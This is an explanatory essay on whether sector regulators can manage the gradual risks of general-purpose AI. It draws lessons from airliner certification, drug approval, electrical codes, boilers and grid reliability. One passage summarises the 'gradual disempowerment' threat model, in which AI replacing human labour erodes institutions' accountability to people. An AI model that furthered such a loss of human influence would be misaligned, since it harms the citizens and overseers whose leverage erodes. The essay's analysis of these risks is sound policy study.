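# Can Sector Regulators Manage the Gradual Risks of General-Purpose AI?

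## What does it mean to say that sector regulators cannot handle AI?

Most countries oversee dangerous products through sector regulators, public bodies whose powers cover one industry or product class. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of airliners, licenses their pilots and oversees their maintenance, while a separate agency regulates medicines. A large AI model fits awkwardly into this arrangement. In the same hour, one model may summarise a patient's notes in a hospital, draft a loan assessment in a bank, mark essays in a school and answer letters for a ministry. A different public body oversees each of those institutions and deals with the model only within its own sector.

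Some governments think sector regulators can handle AI. The United Kingdom has its existing regulators apply AI principles within their current powers, and a government blueprint of October 2025 kept that approach, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Critics argue that the arrangement itself is at fault because sector regulators will miss some AI harms, especially those that build up slowly, even if each regulator does its job well.

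### Sector-bounded hazards and general-purpose technologies

A sector-bounded hazard is a danger that arises within one identifiable industry or product class, such as airliners or medicines. The regulator's jurisdiction roughly matches the scope of the danger, so the regulator that hears of accidents also has the power to act. The dangers of electricity and the internet are not confined to one industry. Economists call such technologies general-purpose and, following Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), identify them by three criteria: most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the fields that adopt them.

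Each criterion creates a different problem for a regulator. Many regulators face the same technology at once because it is widely used. Because it keeps improving, a rule written for this year's version may fit next year's badly. And since adopters build further inventions on it, the maker of the underlying technology cannot list in advance the products a regulator might want to examine.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) treats it as settled that AI meets all three. The OECD's working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes a little more cautiously that generative AI "appears to exhibit" them. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) cite "suggestive evidence". They report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Their examples of further inventions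 include coding assistants and software agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary considerably. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 19.8 per cent in early May 2026, with 39.7 per cent in the information sector, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and about 14 per cent in retail. By the start of October, the same survey showed 24.6 per cent overall and 27.6 per cent in health care, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), using corporate spending data from Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed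 nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI.

Firm size probably explains part of the spread. Baily and colleagues make that point about the Census sample, which contains only a handful of large corporations. Among American firms with 250 or more employees, the rate had reached about 41 per cent by October, as Willison calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). On any of these figures, AI has reached every large sector, and that breadth matters more than the average for deciding who should regulate it. Even restaurants and building firms appear in the Ramp data, though near the bottom.

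### Where a rule can attach

A general-purpose AI model can go into many different products and is, in the words of the EU's AI Act, "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), who quote this definition in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast such models with older systems that developers trained for one job, such as scoring credit applications or screening tenants. Those systems raised much the same worries about fairness and transparency wherever they were used. A general-purpose model can do these jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and the dangers of those uses have little in common.

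General-purpose AI also reaches its users through a chain of firms. The company that trains the model is upstream because it makes the component the others share. The firms and people who build on the model or use it are downstream, such as a software house that adapts it to write clinical notes and the hospital that buys the result. Wang and colleagues point out that a downstream firm can adapt a model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the adaptation is for.

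A rule that applies to one firm in the chain can change how the other firms behave. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a coauthor built a game-theoretic model in which a developer and a downstream company each choose how much to invest in safety and performance, while a regulator sets a minimum safety requirement for one or both. Weak requirements that bind only the downstream company can backfire, the coauthor reports in Fast Company Middle East. This result comes from the model, not from measuring the effects of an existing law.

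Use-based regulation applies to what a technology is used for, whatever the technology. A ban on racial discrimination in lending binds a bank whether a loan officer or an AI model rejects the applicant. Model-level regulation applies to an AI model or its developer, however the model is later used. The usual example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required safety plans from the developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a variant that would cover the few large companies at the frontier and depend less on any one model's properties.

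A horizontal rule applies across all sectors. Data protection law, for example, binds hospitals, banks and schools alike. Horizontal rules can cover uses of AI or the models themselves, and the EU's AI Act does both, with duties for high-risk uses in many sectors and separate duties for the providers of general-purpose models. People who think sector regulators are inadequate often move straight to model-level regulation, though a use-based rule that crosses sectors might address part of their concern. Wang and colleagues are wary of model-level rules, which they argue tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because the features that all uses of a model share are mostly technical, such as its size.

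### Event risk and gradual risk

Event risk is the risk of harm from an incident with a date and a place. The "critical harms" in SB 1047, mass casualties or damage above $500 million, were of this kind. Gradual risk is the risk of harm that builds up through many small changes, none of which is a disaster by itself.

The distinction follows a philosophical one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which separates "decisive" catastrophes, in which an extremely capable AI system abruptly causes ruin, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. The paper is about the end of civilisation or something close to it, but gradual risk also includes harms that never lead to collapse. For example, a population might end up worse informed, or more dependent on a few suppliers, than anyone chose.

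Event risk remains event risk even when the events are numerous. Ten thousand wrong diagnoses are still separate events that a medical regulator can count. The risk is gradual when doctors who rely on a model slowly lose the skill to notice a wrong diagnosis, because no single consultation shows the loss. Gradual change can also lead to an event. When thousands of firms adopt the same model one after another, each decision may be sensible, but together they create the conditions for a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at the same time because they share a component.

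### The argument for insufficiency

The critics' case against sector regulators comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each sector regulator sees, and has power over, only its own domain.
2. Some harms from AI belong to no domain, or only to the sum of many domains.
3. Sector regulators with more money, staff and expertise, but with the same mandates, would still miss those harms.
4. Sector-by-sector oversight is therefore structurally insufficient for those harms.

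Structural insufficiency here means a gap in oversight that more money, staff or expertise would not close while mandates stay the same.

Statutes largely limit each regulator to its own domain. Many product laws narrow a regulator's authority further by making it depend on the product's intended purpose, as stated by the maker, so a firm's own wording can determine whether the regulator may act. But few countries rely on sector regulators alone. Data protection, competition and consumer authorities already work across sectors, and one of them may be responsible for a harm that no sector regulator covers. The argument that sector regulators cannot handle AI concerns what they can manage by themselves.

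Harms without a domain are more contentious. An adult who confides in a general chatbot every evening is not obviously using a medical device, a school or a bank, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible. Other harms come from the combined effect of changes across domains, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of these. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to work, spend and pay taxes. If firms gradually replace human labour with AI, that need weakens in all of them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and companies that profit from AI can spend the money shaping policy and opinion in favour of further replacement. A financial regulator, a media regulator and a labour inspectorate would each see only part of this change,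 and that part might break no rule.

The account is an argument about mechanisms, and there is little measured evidence for it so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. The premise is therefore partly a forecast. Small effects at this stage are consistent with both a gradual harm and a harm that never arrives.

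A harm can span many sectors and still be within reach of their regulators. If ten regulators can each see and reduce a tenth of the harm, the total shrinks even if nobody monitors it. The premise is persuasive where each share is too small for any regulator to have the power to act, or where the shares make one another worse, as Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

AI can also be difficult for sector regulators to govern without being beyond their capacity. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls the governance of general-purpose AI "structurally different" from that of sector-specific tools because use across many sectors complicates evaluation, oversight and the assignment of responsibility. But regulators routinely handle complicated matters when they have enough staff. Kasirzadeh worries about blind spots where risks gather unnoticed, yet she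 would keep sector bodies. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share data, and she reserves centralised control for decisive risks. Sector oversight could therefore be insufficient on its own and still make up most of the remedy.

### Telling a structural gap from a shortage

Evidence can in principle settle the remaining premise, about better-resourced regulators. The test is to look for cases in which a regulator's budget or expertise grew while its mandate stayed the same. If the regulator then caught the harm, the gap was due to a shortage of money or expertise, but if it still missed the harm, the mandate may be at fault.

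The signs of a shortage of money or staff are that the regulator has the legal power to act, often knows of the problem and has a backlog, and that a richer counterpart abroad with similar powers copes. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the American government's "dearth of technical expertise" in frontier AI, and a gap caused by such a shortage can be remedied, however wide it is. A regulator that lacks the will has both the power and the staff but declines to act, until a new head or a court order changes its course under the same statute. In practice the causes mix. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, how the British framework was applied depended at first on each regulator's remit and discretion. Discretion is largely a matter of will, but remit is set by law, so a larger budget would not extend it.

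Different evidence would point to a structural gap. A court might rule that the regulator has no jurisdiction over the harm. Well-funded regulators might miss the harm as often as poorly funded ones, or it might become visible only when someone pools data from several sectors, while each sector's own figures stay within limits. The strongest evidence would be a gap that persisted through budget increases and closed once the legislature changed a mandate. The argument would be weakened most if a sector regulator hired the right people and, under an unchanged statute, caught the kind of harm it was predicted to miss. Inaction alone proves little, because if a regulator never had the staff to look, we can't tell whether its mandate would have sufficed.

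A regulatory commons, meaning a problem that many regulators could address but each has reason to leave to the others, is harder to classify. All of them have the power to act, but more money might change nothing, since each would still have reason to wait. If so, the gap is structural, though the legislature may be able to close it just by making one regulator responsible. Coordination gaps are similarly hard to classify. If regulators may lawfully share data and act together on what they find but have not done so, the gap is organisational, and the claim of structural insufficiency fails for that harm. The claim stands if the law forbids them to share data or if nobody has the authority to act on the combined data.

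## Why do aviation and medicines regulators succeed?

Aviation and medicines are the standard examples of sector regulation that works. This success may come from the boundary around each domain, but it may also come from other features that airliners and medicines share. For example, both stay much the same after approval, and somebody usually notices when they fail badly. An AI model could lack those features even if it did only one job. How much generality makes AI hard to regulate therefore depends on which features make aviation and medicines regulation work.

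### How an airliner stays safe

An airliner needs several approvals before it carries a passenger, beginning with its design. The manufacturer describes the proposed aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the agency writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes the tests, analyses or simulations that will show compliance with each regulation. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, pilots fly them, and the process ends with a type certificate, which approves the design, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Certifying a new type takes five to nine years, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*. Federal law lets the agency delegate part of the checking to qualified people at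 the manufacturer.

A production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build "duplicate products" under the approved design (FAA, *Production Certificates*). To get one, the manufacturer must pass an audit of its quality system. The FAA also evaluates the maintenance the aircraft will need, and airlines must follow an approved maintenance programme for as long as they fly it.

After an aircraft enters service, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the holder of its type certificate to report specified failures, malfunctions and defects to the regulator within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred, even though an airline now operates the aircraft. European rules allow 72 hours and also require a voluntary channel for hazards that the mandatory reports might miss, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*.

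When an aircraft crashes, the state where it happened opens an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international treaty. That state must use a body independent of its own aviation authority, which may have approved whatever failed. The home states of the designer, manufacturer and operator can send representatives. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, says investigators should publish a final report within twelve months if possible. Their only aim is to prevent similar accidents. They do not apportion blame or liability, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. This probably makes witnesses more willing to talk.

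Airworthiness directives make the lessons compulsory. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is likely in others "of the same type design". An operator who ignores the directive breaks the law on every flight. A fault in one aircraft can lead to repairs on every aircraft of that type, including those that have had no problems.

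Aviation's safety record is very good. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. One crash can dominate a single year, so five-year figures are more informative. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, but only four fatal ones. The counts differ partly because IATA leaves out non-fatal accidents with damage below a set cost, while ICAO covers only scheduled flights.

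Many states achieve this without following all the rules. Of the investigations that IATA examined from 2019 to 2023, only 63 per cent produced a report that met the treaty's requirements, and in Africa the share was 19 per cent. Weak local oversight probably matters, since African airlines also had about six times the global accident rate in 2025. But the same few aircraft types fly everywhere, and an airline in a country with a weak regulator still benefits from repairs that the manufacturer's home regulator orders.

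### Why the record is better than the tests

These procedures do not explain how anyone can know that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology at the University of Bristol, thinks nobody could know this in the way regulators officially describe. Regulators commonly require a critical system to have a mean time to failure of at least a billion hours. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a single test system would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. A thousand systems running side by side would still need 114 years.

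In theory, engineers can solve this problem with redundancy, the use of spare elements that can take over when one fails. If one element has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that two independent elements both fail is 0.0001 squared, or one in a hundred million. Laboratory tests can establish each element's chance of failure, and engineers can then multiply these to get the chance that both fail.

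The calculation holds only if the two elements fail independently. Suppose that one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about one in a million, a hundred times higher than the result of multiplying their separate probabilities. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives real cases of such common-mode failures. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The usual reasoning made this so improbable that pilots had learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded and cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems at once.

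So the official method should produce frequent surprises, yet airliners have mostly proved as reliable as their certificates implied. Downer argues that this is because regulators do not really depend on the tests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the changes are small, and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners, although both were expected to save a lot of fuel.

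Stable designs also keep the lessons of accidents useful. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are often very specific, and many would not apply to a radically different aircraft. They also take a huge amount of flying to collect. If the average flight lasts two hours, the world's airlines need about thirteen years to fly a billion hours at the 2025 rate of traffic. A design that changed completely every five years would be obsolete before anyone had checked the original claim.

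### The 737 MAX

The design of the Boeing 737 MAX had changed more than the FAA understood. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the MAX as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA considered the differences from the previous generation minor and amended the existing type certificate in March 2017.

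One of the differences was new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Fortune (2020) reported that it was meant to make the MAX feel the same to fly as the older 737s. MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the fuselage, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

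An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of what MCAS did (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). During development, the system had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive", in the panel's words as quoted by HMG Aerospace, and Boeing had not adequately communicated the change. FlightGlobal reported that the panel also urged the FAA to consider whether variants like the MAX should need entirely new type certificates.

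Downer argues that the good record of the older 737s was evidence about the MAX only where the two were alike. Boeing had changed the control system while trying to keep the plane familiar to pilots, so MCAS had no such record. A stricter rule about what counts as a new design would help only up to a point. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", so the system depends on manufacturers being willing to forgo profitable changes for reasons they cannot quantify.

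Downer himself attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, not to the kind of obscure failure that no test would have caught. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames Boeing's secrecy and an FAA that was too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were defective. But nothing in the case suggests that the FAA lacked a mandate, since it had full authority over the design.

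The later stages of the regime did work, though slowly. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to revise the procedures in the flight manual, and the MAX kept flying. After the second, regulators around the world grounded it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) then replaced the earlier order and required new flight-control software across the fleet. Regulators could not overlook two similar crashes in five months, and the aircraft were alike enough for the same remedy to work on all of them.

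### How a medicine reaches patients

A new medicine often has few near-identical predecessors, so its regulator relies more on experiment. In the United States, a company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people. In the earliest trials, a few dozen volunteers take the drug, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Later trials include up to several hundred patients with the disease. The largest may involve several thousand patients, who are usually assigned at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The FDA then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated indication (a particular condition in a particular group of patients). The company may promote the drug only for that indication, though doctors may prescribe it for others.

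Until 1962, companies did not have to prove to the FDA that their drugs worked. A 1938 law required evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. While the company waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe malformations when women took it early in pregnancy. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide.

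The alarm revived a drug reform bill that had been struggling in Congress. The resulting law, the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled investigations and made the FDA's positive approval a condition of sale. The connection with thalidomide was more political than logical, since the drug's problem was safety, and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. But when the FDA applied the new requirement to drugs that had entered the market since 1938, it eventually classed about a thousand of some 3,400 products as ineffective.

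Thalidomide also shows why the indication matters. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a bone marrow cancer, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. It was the same molecule that Kelsey had held back, but the balance of benefit and risk had changed because it was being used for different conditions in different patients.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report directly. The agency can require new warnings or further studies, or withdraw the approval.

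Reports of this kind work best when the harm is unusual. The malformations that thalidomide caused were otherwise so rare that a few attentive doctors could connect them with the drug. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common among the older people who took it, so no single heart attack gave doctors reason to suspect the drug. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a long randomised trial comparing people who took it with people who did not had shown the increased risk. By then tens of millions of people had used it. Even with one product and one regulator, the harm was hard to detect because it was a small increase in a common condition.

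### What the two regimes need

Airliners and medicines share five conditions that let a single-domain regulator do its job.

| Condition | Airliner | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A type design and its copies | A molecule in a fixed form and dose |
| A stated use | Carrying passengers within set limits of weight, speed and altitude | Treating a named condition in named patients |
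| A countable failure | An accident or reportable defect | A failed trial or an adverse reaction |
| Quick feedback | Defect reports within days | Urgent reports within 15 days; trial results in months or years |
| An accountable licence holder | The holder of the type certificate | The company that holds the approval |

A general-purpose AI model is a definable product in the sense that its developer can freeze a version, number it and keep a copy. But Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that what the model can do also depends on how much computing it uses to answer and on the tools and memory that others connect to it. Aviation has met a related difficulty with software. Its standards require every piece of critical code to trace back to a stated requirement, and a neural network has no such line-by-line correspondence. Zietsman (2026) reports in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*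 that European aviation authorities acknowledge the link is "statistical rather than deterministic". The sector is at least trying to adapt its methods, and an industry standard for AI in aircraft has a target date of December 2026.

The requirement for a stated use is the part of this approach that fits general-purpose AI worst. A developer can truthfully describe a model as a general assistant, but no trial could establish that it is effective as one, because someone must first choose a task to test. Usually a downstream firm or the user makes that choice.

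That also makes failures harder to count. An invented court case is a serious error in a legal brief but acceptable in a novel, so a count of false statements means little without knowing what the user wanted. Some failures, such as disclosing one customer's records to another, are clear in any setting, but gradual harms involve no comparable incidents to count.

Feedback is the condition AI could meet most easily. A popular model handles more tasks in a day than the world's airlines make flights in a year, and its developer can keep records of many of them. But developers keep most of this information to themselves, and AI has no general counterpart to the independent investigators who publish findings for competitors to use. AI errors can also be harder to detect than plane crashes, because users may not notice that an answer is wrong.

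Accountable licence holders exist because the law creates them, and a legislature could create them for AI, as proposed approval schemes would do. The companies that train the largest models are easy to identify. Accountability is harder to assign once a downstream firm has adapted a model or the developer has released it for anyone to download.

### Boundary or stability?

Concorde allows a comparison within aviation. It had regulators and accident investigators like other airliners, but its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while 737s made about 232 million. One Concorde crashed, in 2000. Downer concludes that it was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional jets and that regulators had been wrong about its safety. One crash is weak evidence for a rate, but it is some evidence, because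 an aircraft that averaged one fatal accident per million flights would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of a fatal crash in 50,000.

Nuclear reactors offer stronger evidence. In the United States they have their own regulator with a clearly bounded domain, and it assesses new designs much as the FAA does, with a mix of tests and calculations. But in early 2011 the world had only about 400 working reactors, of several different types, and builders had adapted even similar ones to their sites. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the designs of those plants differed too much from others for the accidents to reveal much about reactors elsewhere. Downer observes that, by the same reasoning, years without an accident at one plant reveal little about another. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher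 rate than official assessments had predicted.

The case of nuclear reactors shows that a single domain is not enough for a regulator to succeed, but it cannot show that one is unnecessary, because reactor regulators have a single domain too. Medicines help here because the FDA can approve the same molecule for several unrelated conditions, as it did with thalidomide, by requiring evidence for each. The agency needs a specific claim to test, and a product with many uses can still come with specific claims. This is easier for medicines than it would be for AI, because the same agency reviews every indication.

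Stability therefore explains much of the success that people attribute to the boundary, at least for event risk. If a developer froze a general-purpose model for ten years, hospitals could count its mistakes in summarising patients' notes, banks could do the same for loan assessments, and each regulator would soon have a solid record for its own sector. But if a manufacturer retrained a diagnostic tool every month, last month's record would be of doubtful value, even if the tool had only one use and one regulator. The FDA already has a partial answer for such products. Zietsman describes how the manufacturer defines in advance which changes it may make and what performance would trigger a new submission.

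Generality still makes the problem worse. A model's good record in drafting letters is poor evidence about its advice on medication, so experience has to build up separately for each use. Asking a developer to keep a model unchanged for ten years would also delay every industry that uses it, whereas waiting for a new wing delays only aviation.

A stable design does much less to remedy gradual risk. Airliner designs are among the most stable of any complex machines, yet every flight last year could have landed safely and still added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and accident investigators would have had no reason to open a case. Similarly, freezing an AI model would make it easier to trace a slow harm to its source, but only if someone had decided to measure the harm.

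## How were electricity and the internet actually regulated?

Electricity and the internet are closer precedents for AI than airliners or medicines, and people who want existing regulators to handle AI often cite electricity. In *Regulating AI*, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, makes the usual point that the United States has no "super-regulator" for everything that runs on electricity. Separate regulators deal with car safety, stock trading and medical devices, and he argues that they should judge AI by its consequences in their own domains, regardless of the methods behind it.

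This is true of electrical products, since no American agency approves everything with a plug, but the companies that generate and deliver electricity are tightly regulated. The economists Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, call electricity "perhaps the quintessential regulated industry", and White (1996), in *Power Struggles*, ranked it among the most tightly regulated parts of the American economy since 1935. Whether the precedent favours Furman therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like an appliance or more like the electricity supply.

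### Fires, deaths and the first codes

In 1880s New York, companies strung telegraph, telephone, burglar alarm and electric light wires above the same streets. By March 1888, when a blizzard brought down poles all over the city, a law already required the companies to bury the wires, but they resisted, according to Virtual New York, a history site from the City University of New York. On 11 October 1889 an electric shock killed John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, and his body hung in the wires for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. The mayor ordered the companies to switch off all high-voltage arc lights that ran on alternating current, History News Network reports. Courts stopped granting injunctions against the removal of the poles, and over the next few years the wires went underground.

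Feeks worked for a telegraph company, and current from the lighting business killed him. The city could deal with both industries because it controlled the streets they shared. It already had the law it needed, and the accident gave it the public support to overcome the companies' lawsuits.

Fires worried insurers more than shocks did. One group of insurers found that 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured had suffered electrical fires, according to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021). Insurance companies began writing their own wiring rules, and by 1896 the United States had five codes that contradicted one another. In March of that year, 23 people from the insurance, electrical, telegraph, railway and building trades met in New York to agree on one. They drew on all five codes and on German and English rules, then sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers. They also worried about being too strict.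 The minutes record a complaint that the Board of Trade in London had made its rules so conservative that they held back the whole business.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters published the *National Electrical Code* in 1897. Its rules covered wiring and apparatus, not what people did with the current. The code was only a recommendation at first, and most inspectors worked for insurers. Today states and cities adopt it as law, and local officials enforce it through building permits and inspections, as IEEE's *National electric code* describes.

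Insurers also wanted to know which equipment was safe. In 1892 they considered refusing cover for the Chicago World's Fair, whose plaster buildings were full of untried wiring, and brought in a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it. Two years later he opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire station, with backing from insurers and some manufacturers. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's own history, reports 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. From 1906 approved products could carry a label, and by 1923 the laboratory was issuing 50 million labels a month. About half of the products submitted passed. All of this happened without a federal statute. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they had a strong reason to want reliable tests.

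They had no such reason to care about lung disease. The laboratory's first official report, in March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper, which Merrill found to be fireproof but useless as electrical insulation. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos prevented fires but killed people who inhaled its fibres, usually decades later, so competent testing for an event risk, fire, had helped to spread a gradual risk, lung disease.

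### Steam boilers

Much earlier, boilers had raised the question of how to regulate a component. Explosions on American steamboats killed hundreds of people in the early nineteenth century, and Congress passed laws in 1838 and 1852. Under the 1852 law, federal inspectors tested boilers under pressure and licensed the engineers who ran them. But the law covered only vessels that carried passengers, so it did not apply to a boiler of the same design in a factory.

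Sector rules for boilers came first, but they left most of the danger in place because it came from the boiler itself, whichever sector used it. Factory boilers kept exploding, and in 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for how boilers were built, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code that other states gradually adopted.

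A rule for the boiler itself works well because excess pressure bursts a weak seam in much the same way in a ship, a school or a laundry, so the inspector does not need to know what the steam is for. It is less clear that AI models have an equivalent of boiler pressure. Wang and colleagues would doubt it, because they think the uses of a general-purpose model share little beyond technical features such as size.

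### Who controlled the supply

Early power stations used direct current, which lost voltage over distance, so each served a small area and needed to run cables along public streets. City governments were therefore the natural regulators, and they granted companies fixed-term franchises. Corruption was common. Lyon and Wilson mention stories of officials who threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe.

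Alternating current travelled much further than direct current. By 1917 a power station of efficient size could serve about a third of the population of an average state, and a single city was too small to oversee it. According to Troesken's *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, Massachusetts was the only state to regulate utilities other than railways in the nineteenth century, and its powers were limited. The Cato Institute's *History of Electricity Regulation* treats 1907 as the turning point, when Wisconsin and New York created powerful commissions. Another 22 states switched to state regulation between 1911 and 1915.

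These commissions mainly controlled prices and investment, and they may not have done it well. A 1978 study found that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation early, which suggested that utilities had captured their regulators. But higher prices might also have been needed to persuade investors to build power stations. Lyon and Wilson tested the two explanations by looking at investment. Utilities that had captured their regulators would have built less, to restrict output and keep prices high, whereas fairer and more secure terms for investors would have led utilities to build more. Using census figures for 1902 to 1937, they found that investment fell substantially after states took over regulation from cities. The result is not conclusive, because states did not switch at random and other research links early adoption to shortages of capacity. It still lends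 some support to Furman's warning that large companies could capture an AI super-regulator.

Even the supply of electricity never had a single regulator. State commissions also lacked authority over wholesale sales across state lines, a problem that more funding could not fix. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price at which a local company sold power to a utility in Massachusetts, because only Congress could regulate trade between states. Massachusetts had no power over the seller either. In 1935 Congress passed an Act that extended the Federal Power Commission, created in 1920 to license water power, to these interstate wholesale sales. The Act limited federal power to "those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States", aTphrase the Supreme Court quoted in a 1964 case. Congress put the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in charge of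 the utilities' holding companies, whose speculative finances had alarmed investigators, as EBSCO's *Public Utilities Act* explains.

### The 2003 blackout

After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, utilities formed a council to write reliability standards for the grid. It began work in 1968 and later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), members followed the standards voluntarily, under peer pressure. By 1998, the council's own advisers and a government task force had both concluded that voluntary compliance would not survive competition between power companies and that the standards had to be mandatory. Several bills to require compliance failed in Congress.

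On 14 August 2003 the grid failed again. More than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. An Ohio utility had let trees grow into its high-voltage lines, and investigators found that violations of the voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Two years later Congress enacted NERC's proposed text almost word for word. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), successor to the Federal Power Commission, certified NERC to write and enforce the standards and approved a first set of 83.

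The gap here was almost entirely structural. The council had the experts and had diagnosed the problem years earlier, but it could not compel anyone to act. A statute changed that, which more engineers could not have done. Large failures have still occurred. In February 2021, a freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the regulators have since added mandatory cold-weather standards.

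Under the U.S. Code, the new power binds "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", meaning the high-voltage network and the generators that keep it stable. It does not cover local distribution, and FERC cannot use it to set safety standards or to order anyone to build a power station. FERC leaves retail sales to the states. According to FERC's *Commission's Responsibilities*, states also oversee the safety of power projects once they are running, except for hydropower.

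| Part of the system | Who governs it in the United States | What the rules attach to |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage grid | FERC and NERC | Everyone connected to the network |
| Local supply and retail prices | Mostly state commissions | The utility |
| Wiring in buildings | Local inspectors, using the national code | The installation |
| Household appliances | Private testing laboratories and, since 1973, the Consumer Product Safety Commission | The product |
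| Specialised uses | Sector regulators, such as the FDA for medical devices | The device or activity |

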